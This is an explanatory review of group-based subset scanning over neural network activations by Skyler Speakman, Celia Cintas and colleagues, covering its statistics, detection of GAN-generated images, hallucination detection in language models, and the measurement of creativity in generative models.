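# Group-based subset scanning for synthetic and out-of-distribution content: the work of Skyler Speakman and colleagues at IBM Research Africa

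## How group-based subset scanning works

Group-based subset scanning is a statistical method for detecting when a neural network's inputs differ from its normal data. Given a batch of inputs, such as photographs, it searches for a group that shares an unusual pattern in the network's internal signals. Researchers at IBM Research Africa and their collaborators have applied it to synthetic photographs, to "creative" outputs of generative models, and to pictures of skin conditions missing from a classifier's training data. The method needs only a trained network and a set of normal inputs, with no retraining or labelled examples of the anomaly.

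A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many computing units, or nodes, and each node produces a number, its activation, for any input. A layer that applies 16 filters to an image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, has 16,384 nodes. The method looks for anomalies in a layer's activation space, which is the activations of all its nodes, rather than in the pixels.

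Searching for groups of inputs matters because an anomaly can be too faint to show in any one input. The idea comes from disease surveillance. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, gives the example of a 20% rise in fever at three local hospitals. The rise is hard to tell from ordinary variation at one hospital, and hard to see in the city's total because that includes so many unaffected hospitals. It is much easier to detect in the combined count for those three hospitals alone. McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, describe smugglers who hollow out pineapples and fill them with drugs. One heavy shipment may mean little, but a set of pineapple shipments from the same country that are all somewhat too heavy is suspicious. The search has to find the relevant attribute (weight) as well as the relevant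 shipments. In a neural network, it looks for inputs instead of shipments and nodes instead of attributes.

Skyler Speakman worked on these methods before anyone applied them to neural networks. He took his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University, where Neill had found the mathematical shortcut that makes the search feasible. Speakman co-authored the 2013 paper, which combined that shortcut with a score that assumes no particular shape for the data. He was first author of *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* (2016), which extended the exact search to more score functions and let the user add prior beliefs about which elements belong to the anomaly. He was also first author of *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations* (2018), which applied the approach to neural networks, initially to detect adversarial noise (small changes to an image that make a classifier err). In *Deep Mining*, Speakman,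 Cintas and colleagues (2020) went from single inputs to groups of images that they call "weird together". By 2022 he led the AI Sciences team at IBM Research Africa, according to his speaker's page at DS-I Africa (2022), a health data science consortium. He co-authored all three applications; Celia Cintas led the work on generated images and on creativity, and Hannah Kim led the work on skin images.

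### From activations to p-values

Cintas, Speakman and colleagues describe a three-step procedure in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021), and *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) follows the same steps. The researchers first run background samples, which they know to be normal, through the network and record every node's activation. They then run the test batch through the same network and compare each activation with the background activations at that node. Finally, they search the results for the most anomalous combination of inputs and nodes.

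The comparison produces an empirical p-value for each test image at each node. With Z background samples, it is

p = (1 + number of background activations at least as large) / (Z + 1)

Suppose Z is 999. If 29 background images activate a node at least as strongly as the test image does, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. If none does, it is 0.001. The ones added to the numerator and denominator keep the p-value above zero, because a finite sample cannot justify certainty. The size of the background set therefore limits how small a single p-value can be. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) used 7,000 background images, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.00014.

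This p-value is one-sided, so only unusually high activations make it small. The group later revised this choice. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that ties increase the p-value.

Converting activations to p-values puts all nodes on one scale. Raw activations in some layers are heavily skewed or have two peaks, so a score that assumes a bell curve would fit them badly. P-values avoid this problem because they use only each activation's rank against the background activations. If test images come from the same source as the background images, their p-values at each node are roughly uniform between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05 and about 1% below 0.01. This depends on a representative background. A harmless change, such as a different camera, could also produce many small p-values.

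### Scoring a subset

The p-values for a batch of M images and a layer of J nodes form a matrix with M rows and J columns. Any subset of images and nodes defines a block of this matrix, whose rows and columns need not be adjacent. The method tests whether the block contains more small p-values than expected by chance.

Let N be the number of p-values in the block, α a threshold such as 0.05, and N_α the number of p-values at or below it. In normal data the expected value of N_α is αN, and McFowland and colleagues point out that this holds whether or not the p-values are independent of one another. A non-parametric scan statistic measures how far the actual count exceeds the expected one. The Berk-Jones version is

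N × KL(N_α/N, α), where KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two proportions. It is zero when they are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Multiplying by N gives the same gap more weight when it is based on more p-values. The result is a log-likelihood ratio that compares the hypothesis that the p-values are uniform with the hypothesis that small p-values are over-represented.

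Higher Criticism, the alternative score, divides the excess by its standard deviation:

|N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α))

This standard deviation is correct if the p-values are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring nodes because they often respond to overlapping parts of an image.

For example, a matrix of 20 images and 50 nodes has 1,000 p-values. Ten of the images share an anomaly that affects ten of the nodes. In that block of 100 p-values, 20 fall below 0.05, where chance would give five. The other 900 contain 45 below 0.05, the number expected by chance, so the whole matrix has 65.

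| Subset | α | N | N_α | Expected | Berk-Jones | Higher Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images × 10 nodes | 0.05 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 14.0 | 6.9 |
| Whole matrix | 0.05 | 1,000 | 65 | 50 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| One p-value of 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 31.6 |

The block and the whole matrix have the same excess of 15 small p-values, but the whole matrix also contains 900 uninformative p-values that dilute this excess, so an overall average would largely hide the pattern.

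The last row of the table shows why Higher Criticism tends to return small subsets with extreme p-values. One activation at the 0.001 level easily outscores the block of 100 on Higher Criticism but scores well below it on Berk-Jones. When all k p-values in a subset are at or below α, Berk-Jones equals k ln(1/α) and Higher Criticism equals √(k(1 − α)/α). Doubling the number of such p-values doubles the Berk-Jones score but raises Higher Criticism by only 41%. Making α a hundred times smaller multiplies Higher Criticism by about ten, while Berk-Jones grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Berk-Jones therefore seems better suited to an anomaly that affects many nodes slightly.

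With either score, the method tries many values of α and keeps the highest result, so it can detect a few extreme p-values or a larger number of mild ones without anyone choosing between them in advance.

### Searching without trying every subset

Twenty images have 2^20 subsets, about a million, and 50 nodes have about 10^15. Real layers have thousands of nodes, so scoring every combination is infeasible. Neill showed that for many useful scores, most subsets can never have the highest score, and called this the linear-time subset scanning property.

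With the nodes and α fixed, every image contributes the same number of p-values. For the scores used here, the score of a set of images therefore depends only on how many images it contains and how many small p-values they have in total. The best set of three images must be the three with the most small p-values, since swapping in any other image cannot raise the count, and the same holds for every other size. It is therefore enough to sort the images by their share of small p-values and score the top one, the top two, and so on up to all M. The best of these M candidates is guaranteed to be the best of all 2^M subsets.

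In the example, if the search keeps the ten affected nodes fixed and each of the ten anomalous images has two small p-values at those nodes, the top five images score 7.0, the top ten score 14.0, and all 20 score 8.5. The score rises as the search adds anomalous images and falls once it starts adding normal ones.

The procedure repeats this for each α. McFowland and colleagues proved that only values of α that occur among the p-values need testing, while Cintas and colleagues test evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

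The same reasoning also makes it possible to fix the images, sort the nodes, and test the top-ranked sets. A group-based scan starts from a random choice of images and nodes, finds the best images for those nodes, then finds the best nodes for those images, and repeats these two steps until the score stops rising.

Each of these steps is exact, but the search as a whole is only guaranteed to find a local maximum, a block that can't be improved by changing only the images or only the nodes. Changing both at once might still improve it. For example, if a batch contains two unrelated anomalies, each affecting its own images and nodes, a search that starts among the weaker anomaly's nodes will select the images that go with it, which lead back to the same nodes. The search may then never reach the stronger anomaly.

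The usual remedy is to restart from many random positions and keep the best result. In experiments by McFowland and colleagues, 50 restarts found a nearly optimal subset with high probability, and each run needed fewer than three rounds on average. But their data were tables of customs, hospital and network records, with far fewer columns than a large neural layer has nodes, so 50 restarts may not be enough for such a layer.

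### Scanning one image

An individual scan applies the same score to a single image and searches over nodes only. The search then needs no alternation, and the formula collapses. With one image there is one p-value per node, and for a given α the best subset consists of exactly those nodes whose p-values are at or below α. Every p-value in the subset counts as small, so N_α = N = k, and the Berk-Jones score is k ln(1/α). For a given k this is largest when α is as small as it can be while still admitting k nodes, which means setting it equal to p_k, the k-th smallest p-value. The best score for the image is therefore

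the maximum over k of k × ln(1/p_k)

The algorithm in the 2020 paper by Cintas and colleagues sorts the p-values, scores the smallest one, then the two smallest, and so on, up to a chosen ceiling on α, and keeps the subset with the highest score.

In this example, scanning images individually can miss the anomaly. An anomalous image has on average four small p-values, two among the ten affected nodes and two by chance among the other 40. A normal image averages 2.5. If the nodes were independent, nearly a quarter of normal images would have four or more, so an anomalous image hardly stands out. The useful evidence is that ten images have small p-values concentrated at the same ten nodes, which a scan of one image cannot detect.

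### Reading the score

In entirely normal data, a block chosen in advance would rarely reach a Berk-Jones score of 14.0. With independent p-values, 20 or more out of 100 would fall below 0.05 only about once in ten million tries. But the scan chose this block by searching the data. There are about 1.9 × 10^15 ways to pick ten images from 20 and ten nodes from 50, and in entirely normal data some 200 million of those blocks would, on average, score at least as high by chance.

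Smaller subsets raise the same difficulty. A single image with five p-values below 0.05 scores 5 × ln(20), or 15.0, which is higher than the anomalous block's score. Nearly nine in ten normal batches of this size would contain at least one such image. The maximum score is computed from p-values but is not itself a p-value. Because it is the highest score among a very large number of subsets, it will be large whether or not anything is wrong.

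Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, measured this effect for scans that look for connected groups in a network. They simulated p-values with no anomaly present and estimated the highest Berk-Jones score a scan would find, which was about 132 on random networks of 1,000 points and 2,677 on a real network of some 21,000. A true anomaly has to exceed such scores to be noticed, so faint ones are missed. The search also tended to return subsets that were too large, with many members included by chance. Scans of activations do not require the chosen nodes to be connected, so the same set of p-values gives them more subsets to choose from, which can only raise the maximum score expected by chance.

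A batch's score is therefore best compared with the maximum scores of normal batches. McFowland and colleagues describe creating many replica batches from normal data, running the full search on each, and counting how many outscore the test batch. If B of T replicas do, the test batch's p-value is (B + 1)/(T + 1). The replicas have to be the same size as the test batch, because larger batches can reach higher scores by chance. For neural networks, it also seems better to use real normal images than to draw p-values at random, since real images preserve the tendency of related nodes to rise and fall together. Every replica needs a complete scan, so the method requires a lot of computation.

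Researchers who already know which batches contain anomalies can skip the calibration. They scan both kinds and report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous batch scores above a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so inflated scores do not matter, provided that the normal batches went through the same search. Someone with a single unlabelled batch still needs a threshold from normal batches to interpret its score.

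In a group-based scan, each case to be classified is a whole batch of images. Cintas and colleagues use AUC, which they also call detection power, to measure how well the scan distinguishes batches with some synthetic images from batches with none. They use precision and recall to measure how well it identifies the synthetic images within a batch. Precision is the share of images in the returned subset that are synthetic, and recall is the share of the batch's synthetic images that the subset includes. If a batch of 100 images has 20 synthetic ones and the scan returns 25 images, 15 of them synthetic, precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.75. Detection power could still be 1.0, because the scan can separate the two kinds of batch perfectly even if the subsets it returns include real images and miss some synthetic ones.

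An individual scan has to separate one image from another, while a group-based scan separates batches and can pool evidence from many images. Speakman and colleagues found in *Deep Mining* that detection power rises with the proportion of anomalous images in the batch. A higher AUC for groups is therefore partly due to the easier task, and does not by itself mean that the scan is better at picking out individual images.

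## Detecting images made by generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other: a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. SubsetGAN uses subset scanning to detect GAN-generated images. In the 2021 workshop paper *SubsetGAN*, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues report "consistently higher detection power than existing detection methods". Cintas and colleagues give the detailed results in the preprint on synthesized content, which *Pattern Recognition Letters* published in 2022. Those results are strong, but they do not show that SubsetGAN's detection power is consistently higher.

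SubsetGAN is based on the hypothesis that generated images share a trace. Every image from a generator passes through the same layers, so even two faces that look nothing alike may carry the same marks of how they were made. One likely source of these marks is up-sampling, in which the generator enlarges a small grid of numbers into a full picture. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, built a detector called AutoGAN around the artifacts of this step. If the trace raises the activations of the same nodes across many images, a group-based scan can combine the evidence from those images.

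### The experiments

Cintas and colleagues scanned the discriminators of several GANs and two classifiers that separate fake images from real ones. The generated images came from four GANs: PGGAN, which makes whole faces of people who do not exist; StarGAN, which edits features such as hair colour in existing photographs; CycleGAN, which turned pictures of horses into pictures of zebras; and DCGAN, an older and simpler design. The background set had 5,000 real images, and 10% to 50% of the images in each contaminated batch were generated.

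Individual scans of the discriminators reached an AUC of 0.950 on PGGAN faces, 0.999 on StarGAN edits and 0.973 on the zebras. Group-based scans reached 0.999, 1.0 and 0.997. Scans of the fake-image classifiers did almost as well, with 0.941 for single images and 0.994 for groups.

Picking out the generated images within a batch is harder, especially when there are few of them. In one layer of the PGGAN discriminator, scaleLayers.1.0, precision was 0.941 when half the batch was generated but 0.483 when a tenth was. In the second case, slightly more than half of the images the scan returned were real photographs, though generated images were still almost five times as common in its selection as in the batch. At that precision, the scan is useful for deciding which images a person should check first, but far too unreliable for deleting images automatically.

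Grouping can also lower detection power. In DCGAN's layer Conv2d_2, with 30% of the batch generated, the group-based scan had an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.956 for the individual scan. A plausible reason is that searching more subsets also raises the scores of clean batches, so a batch with a minority of generated images may not score higher than a clean one. Cintas and colleagues recommend individual scans when generated images make up 10% of the batch or less. Users have to guess that share in advance, because it is unknown on most websites.

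The strongest practical argument for grouping is speed. Scanning 1,000 images together took 248.5 seconds, about four times the 62 seconds needed for one image. Calibration would still be slow. At that rate, comparing one batch of 1,000 images with 999 clean replicas, as McFowland and colleagues' procedure might require, would take about 69 hours, although the replica scans could run in parallel and their results could be reused for later batches of the same size.

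### Comparison with other detectors

The 2021 study mainly compares SubsetGAN with *FakeSpotter* (Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019), which also works from activations. FakeSpotter passes each face through a face-recognition network and counts how many nodes in each layer exceed that layer's average activation. A small classifier learns to identify fake faces from these counts. For each GAN, it trained on 5,000 real and 5,000 fake faces and was tested on another 1,000 of each. FakeSpotter uses only the total count from each layer, without searching for the most informative nodes as SubsetGAN does.

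| AUC | Individual scan | Group-based scan | FakeSpotter | AutoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN faces | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.948 |
| StarGAN edits | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.656 |

On StarGAN edits, SubsetGAN clearly outperforms the other detectors even when it scans one image at a time. On PGGAN faces, FakeSpotter outperforms SubsetGAN's individual scan, which performs about as well as AutoGAN. FakeSpotter also has higher precision (0.986 against 0.941) and recall (0.987 against 0.900) on PGGAN, even though SubsetGAN's figures come from batches in which half the images were generated, the condition that favours it most.

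SubsetGAN ranks first on both GANs only by its group-based AUC, which is for whole batches, while FakeSpotter's AUC is for single faces. A detector that classifies single images can also classify batches by counting the images it flags. FakeSpotter's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 1.4% of real faces. In a batch of 100 faces with ten fakes, it would flag about 11 on average, compared with one or two in a batch of 100 real faces. If its errors are independent, this count would separate the two kinds of batch almost perfectly. The same error rates imply a precision of about 0.89 when a tenth of the faces are fake, well above the scan's 0.483.

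These comparisons are rough, because the detectors probably never ran on the same images. The FakeSpotter and AutoGAN figures in the SubsetGAN study match those of Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues to three decimals, which suggests that Cintas and colleagues took them from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the detectors. A difference of a few hundredths could therefore come from the choice of test faces.

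### Where generated images enter the method

The scan needs no labelled examples of fake images, but the networks that Cintas and colleagues scanned needed them for training. A discriminator learns to separate real images from its generator's output, and Cintas and colleagues retrained both fake-image classifiers on generated samples. FakeSpotter's face-recognition network, by contrast, learned to identify people, and the method uses labelled fakes only to train the small classifier on top.

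This matters most when the generator is unknown, because someone who makes fake faces with a private GAN is unlikely to publish its discriminator, and an investigator would have to scan a different network. The fake-image classifiers come closer to that situation, and their AUC of 0.941 on single images is encouraging. A stricter test would scan a network trained without generated images.

Other researchers have tried to detect GAN images without training on images from the target generator. Zhang and colleagues' AutoGAN passes real photographs through a simulated generator to imitate GAN artifacts, then trains a classifier on the results. They report that a classifier trained on 4,000 ordinary photographs and their simulated counterparts worked "reasonably well" on CycleGAN images, although results on paintings were poor. Leyva, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Data-agnostic face image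 synthesis detection using Bayesian CNNs*, trained a network on real faces alone and classified any face that fitted its model badly as synthetic. The method was competitive with detectors trained on synthetic faces, but the researchers had to inspect validation samples to choose a new cut-off after each training run.

### Which layer to scan

The results also depend heavily on which layer the user scans. In DCGAN's last convolutional layer, the group-based scan with the Berk-Jones score had an AUC of 0.062 when half the images were generated, which is much worse than guessing. The layer still contains useful information, because clean batches scored higher than contaminated ones about 94% of the time. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of 0.938.

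One-sided p-values could produce this reversal. If generated images activate this layer's nodes less strongly than real images do, their p-values would lie close to 1, and very few would fall below the threshold. In a batch of 50 real and 50 generated images, only the real ones would produce small p-values by chance, while in a clean batch all 100 images would. The clean batch would therefore nearly always contain the higher-scoring subset. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and a scan for unusually low activations in the same layer would test it.

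Choosing the layer also requires labelled examples, because someone with only real images cannot tell whether a given layer will produce an AUC of 0.999 or 0.062. *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection* (2024), which describes a different kind of detector, argues that the final features of large pre-trained models mostly describe what an image shows, while detection depends more on fine detail, and so it uses intermediate layers. Guo, Dong and Gu (2026), in *Reading, Not Adapting*, avoid the choice by combining information from many depths of the network. A scan could do something similar by treating the nodes of several layers as one set, but the search would take longer and chance alone would produce higher scores.

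### Scanning both tails

In later work on language models, Speakman, Cintas and others at IBM Research Africa extended the scan to unusually low activations. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) looked for false statements such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". They observed that false statements raise activations at some nodes and lower them at others. One of their two new methods scans separately for high and low activations, then combines the sentences from both scans. The other uses two-sided p-values, removes the sentences it finds and scans the rest again. They write in the main text that earlier scans looked at the left tail, but the formula and the appendix both indicate the right tail, the side of high activations.

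The test batches contained 800 statements about cities, 80 of them false, and the background consisted of true statements about cities. The researchers compared the scan with a supervised classifier trained on 1,739 false statements and about as many true ones, all on other topics. The results below are averages over ten random batches and use activations from OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters.

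| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Combined scan | 0.450 | 0.605 | 107 |
| 20 | Supervised classifier | 0.330 | 0.742 | 180 |
| 24 | Combined scan | 0.693 | 0.418 | 61 |
| 24 | Supervised classifier | 0.274 | 0.752 | 220 |

At layer 20, the scan found about 48 of the 80 false statements and wrongly flagged 59 true ones. The classifier found 59 false statements but wrongly flagged about 120 true ones. Rateike and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better. The scan had an advantage in this comparison because its background data came from the same topic as the test, while the classifier had no training examples about cities. On BERT, an older and smaller language model, the precision of both methods stayed near 0.1, roughly the same as random selection.

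Scanning the second tail did not always add information. When half the statements were false, the scans for high and low activations each returned about a quarter of the false statements and no true ones. Combining them barely raised recall, so the two scans must have found nearly the same sentences, although they had no nodes in common. The false statements affected so many nodes that either tail was enough. Adding the scan for low activations should help more in a layer where nearly all the affected nodes shift downward, because the scan for high activations would miss them. DCGAN's last convolutional layer may be such a case, but the language-model experiments cannot show whether it is.

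Rateike and colleagues also point out that the scan can show the presence of an anomaly but not its absence. A low score may mean that the batch is clean, or that the network does not encode the difference between normal and anomalous data. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a batch of images is real.

### Detectors since SubsetGAN

Cintas and colleagues tested only GANs, and most image generators now in use work differently. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Or and Azencot (2025) observe in *Unraveling Hidden Representations* that trained detectors typically generalize only within one family of generators, so success on GANs is a poor guide to success on diffusion models.

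Like SubsetGAN, the leading approach in 2026 uses the internal features of a network without changing the network. The network is usually a very large, general-purpose image model, and a linear classifier learns to separate real from generated images using its features. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trained such classifiers on images from a single diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. With features from Meta's DINOv3, accuracy averaged 94.0% on images collected from social media and online communities, where most specialized detectors scored below 65%. It also reached 99.1% on images from BigGAN, although the classifier's training set contained no GAN images. On recent generators including GPT-4o and Nano Banana, the best of these classifiers averaged 90.7%. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026)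 reports a similar gap on recent generators, with three older detectors averaging 62% to 70% and two built on modern pre-trained models averaging 83% and 87%.

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone and measured an average AUC of 0.988 across ten generators with the largest DINOv3 model. The lowest AUC was 0.922, on Adobe's Firefly. To find out what these detectors respond to, they used a diffusion model to regenerate real photographs almost identically. The detector's scores moved towards "fake" although the content had not changed, and the regenerated images varied less than real ones. This is good evidence that diffusion models, like GANs, leave a shared trace, which a group-based scan needs.

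Part of the success may come from generated images in the pre-training data. Zhou and colleagues compared the web-trained DINOv3 with a version trained only on satellite images. The web version recognized 89.5% of the generated images in one test set, compared with 12.1% for the satellite version. The training sets differ in other ways, including their size and how rarely satellite images show everyday scenes, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause. Cozzolino and colleagues found near-perfect detection on images from two generators released in November 2025 and January 2026, too late for their images to have been in the pre-training data. The detector may need exposure to generated images, but it does not need examples from each generator.

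These detectors have clear weaknesses. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the DINOv3 classifier recognized 93% of generated images in their original form, 71% after they passed through a social media app, and 65% after someone photographed or scanned them from a screen or print. It caught only 45% to 61% of images in which a generator had altered one region.

Transfer between families of generators can also fail completely. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, used features from CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images to captions. On a collection of mostly GAN images, their detector had an average precision of 0.96 after training on GAN images but 0.42 after training on diffusion images. In one analysis of this transfer the AUC was 0.094, a reversal nearly as complete as SubsetGAN's 0.062. The cause is different, since this classifier learned from labelled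 examples a direction that pointed the wrong way for GANs. An older image model and a much smaller training set probably explain the contrast with Zhou and colleagues' result on BigGAN.

More varied training data seems to be the most reliable remedy. Willi and colleagues report that a detector trained on images from 4,803 generators scored 0.97 on the same GAN-heavy collection. *SSAFE* (2026) also finds large differences between recent generators and recommends drawing training and test images from many of them.

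None of these studies includes SubsetGAN as a baseline, and there seems to be no published comparison on modern generators. A fair test would scan DINOv3's activations on the images that Zhou and colleagues used, with real photographs as the background. It would also have to apply the linear classifier to whole batches, so that both methods could pool evidence across images.

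## Measuring creativity in generative models

Computational creativity is the study of machines that make new and worthwhile things, such as pictures, stories or designs. Human judgement is the accepted test of whether an output is creative, but it is slow and expensive, and people often disagree. Automatic measures mostly check how far an output differs from the training data, without connecting that difference to what happened inside the network that produced it.

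*Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* looks for signs of creativity in the activations of the network that generates images, whereas SubsetGAN scans networks that judge them. Cintas, Das and colleagues hypothesize that creative content leaves "a subtle but systematic trace" in the generator's activations, which a scan of many images could detect. The 2021 workshop version tested this on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes. The 2022 version, for the AI conference IJCAI, added a mixed dataset, a generator of paintings, a study with volunteers and a comparison with existing novelty scores.

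### The creative decoder

Most of the experiments use a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. After training, the decoder can turn a random list of numbers into a new image. Because it was trained to reconstruct the training images, most of its new images look like them.

Das, Quanz and colleagues (2020), in *Toward A Neuro-inspired Creative Decoder*, found a way to make a generative model's output less conventional without retraining the model. They took the idea from brain imaging of two networks, one associated with spontaneous thought and the other with focused attention. The two often work against each other, but they are more strongly coupled in creative people. The creative decoder loosely imitates this coupling by activating nodes that are usually quiet alongside those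 that are already active.

The method first identifies nodes in a decoder layer that rarely activate on the training data. For each new image, it picks one of these nodes at random and adds the others most correlated with it, usually for a total of five. It sets each one to twice its highest activation during training, and the rest of the decoder turns the altered layer into an image. Digits became unfamiliar symbols, and clothes became objects such as a shirt with one sleeve.

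Nine people labelled about 500 images per dataset without knowing which method had produced each one. They could call an image creative (different from the training data and meaningful or useful), novel but not creative, neither novel nor creative, or inconclusive. A label counted if more than three people agreed on it. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains clothes, shoes and bags, and Combo mixes the two.

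| Dataset | Decoder | Creative | Novel but not creative | Not novel or creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Creative | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| MNIST | Regular | 10% | 3% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Creative | 27% | 52% | 14% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Regular | 13% | 8% | 76% |
| Combo | Creative | 26% | 54% | 17% |
| Combo | Regular | 23% | 17% | 55% |

The choice of nodes seems to matter, because switching on random inactive nodes produced fewer creative images (24% on MNIST and 17% on Fashion-MNIST) than the creative decoder did. But about half of the creative decoder's images were novel without being creative, and on Combo it produced hardly more creative images than the regular decoder.

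### Scanning the decoder

Cintas and colleagues used these labels to test the scan. They recorded background activations from 250 inputs, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/251, or about 0.004. The test set had 100 normal images from the regular decoder, 100 that annotators had labelled creative, and 100 labelled not novel or creative. Creative images made up 10% to 50% of each contaminated batch. The researchers scanned both the activations and the pixels using the Berk-Jones score.

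| AUC | Scanned data | 50% creative | 10% creative | Individual scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Activations | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.531 |
| MNIST | Pixels | 0.971 | 0.791 | 0.255 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Activations | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.596 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.952 | 0.743 | 0.381 |
| Combo | Activations | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.626 |
| Combo | Pixels | 0.921 | 0.713 | 0.490 |

Scanning pixels works nearly as well as scanning activations when half the batch is creative. When only a tenth is creative, the AUC for activations stays near 0.95 or above, while the AUC for pixels falls below 0.80.

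Individual scans of activations do little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.531. Reversing the individual scan's ranking on MNIST pixels would give 0.745, so scanning activations instead of pixels does not help in every setting.

Cintas and colleagues also plotted the activations of the anomalous nodes along their main directions of variation. Normal and creative images formed distinct groups on MNIST but partly overlapped on Fashion-MNIST and Combo. The researchers expect more overlap as the data become more complex.

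### Paintings and volunteers

Cintas and colleagues applied the same intervention to a harder case, ArtGAN, which was trained on paintings from WikiArt. When half of each batch came from the creative version, group-based scans of two layers had AUCs of 0.905 and 0.913, compared with 0.762 for pixels. Individual scans were again close to guessing, at 0.571 and 0.528. Nobody had labelled these paintings for creativity, so the AUCs measure how well the scan separates modified from unmodified generation, not creative from uncreative paintings.

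The researchers used the scan's scores to select images, and ten volunteers then judged three sets of eleven. The volunteers saw an ordinary ArtGAN image as a baseline and answered yes or no when asked whether each selected image was creative compared with it. An image counted as creative if more than five volunteers said yes, and on average 78% of the images met this threshold.

This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many unselected images would have passed the same test. Judging by the earlier labels, the number could be high. On Fashion-MNIST, annotators called 27% of the creative decoder's images creative and another 52% novel but not creative. If people given only a yes-or-no choice accepted both kinds, 79% would pass without any selection by the scan. Results on digits and clothes are a poor guide to paintings, but the study needed a control group of unselected images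 from the same generator.

In their comments, the volunteers described creative images as changing one property of the baseline, such as its colours or structure. They rejected images that were blurred or too similar to the baseline, and ones that kept none of its structure.

Cintas and colleagues also compared the selected images with non-creative ones on three existing novelty scores. Two of these measure how well an image fits the normal data, so more unusual images score lower. The selected images scored lower on both: 5.81 ± 0.35 against 6.59 ± 0.20 with a one-class support vector machine, and −0.52 ± 0.01 against −0.47 ± 0.01 with an isolation forest. The third score, reconstruction error, is usually higher for novel images, but the two groups overlapped almost completely, at 59.0 ± 5.9 for the selected images and 58.1 ± 4.2 for the others.

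### Creativity or the intervention

A simpler possible explanation for the high AUCs is that the scan detects the creative decoder's intervention, whether or not the image is creative. The decoder forces quiet nodes to unusually high activations, which are what the scan searches for.

A node set to twice its training maximum should exceed all 250 background activations and receive the smallest possible p-value. In most normal images the same node has an activation of zero, which ties with the lowest background value and gives a p-value of 1.

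The weak individual scans fit this explanation. Five p-values of 1/251 have a Berk-Jones score of 5 × ln(251), or about 28. But the layer that Das and colleagues altered has 1,000 nodes. If a normal image's p-values in that layer were uniform, its highest score would typically be around 1,000/e, or 368, by chance. Five altered nodes would therefore be hard to detect in one image. Across a batch, the altered nodes would keep coming from the same pool of up to about 140 quiet nodes, and a group-based scan could find that pattern.

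Whether this happened depends on which layer of the VAE decoder Cintas and colleagues scanned, and they do not specify the layer. Das and colleagues altered the last of three hidden layers. Activations only pass forward, so scanning an earlier layer could not have detected the change.

Some evidence suggests that the scan detected more than the intervention. Some of the images labelled creative came from the regular decoder, where there was no intervention to detect. If each decoder supplied half the images, the label shares imply that the creative decoder produced about 80% of the images labelled creative in MNIST, but only 53% in Combo. A scan that detected only the intervention should therefore have done worse on Combo. Instead, the scan's AUC was about as high on Combo as on MNIST for batches, and higher for single images. The true proportions are unknown, so this evidence is weak.

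Cintas and colleagues also found that creative images produced larger anomalous subsets of nodes than normal or non-creative images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This comparison may mostly be between decoders, because about 89% of the non-creative MNIST images came from the regular decoder, under the same assumption of equal numbers. The researchers themselves describe the larger subsets as consistent with how the creative decoder works. The result would be good evidence for a trace of creativity if all the images came from the same decoder.

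The existing labels would allow a direct test of whether the scan detects creativity or the intervention. Creative images from the regular decoder should score higher than unoriginal images from the creative decoder if the scan detects creativity, and lower if it detects the intervention.

### Novelty without creativity

Even if the scan responds to a property of the images, that property may be novelty rather than creativity. The comparison images were labeled "not novel or creative", so they differed from the creative images in both respects. Testing images that were novel but not creative would have separated the two. The creative decoder produced more of these than any other kind, but the reported tests do not include them.

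Existing novelty scores can separate creative images from ordinary ones but fail to distinguish them from images that are novel but uncreative. On MNIST, Das and colleagues measured an average reconstruction distance of 5.36 for creative images, 5.49 for novel but uncreative ones and 3.08 for the rest. Combining several scores helped somewhat. A classifier that did this predicted whether people found a Fashion-MNIST image creative with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the best single score.

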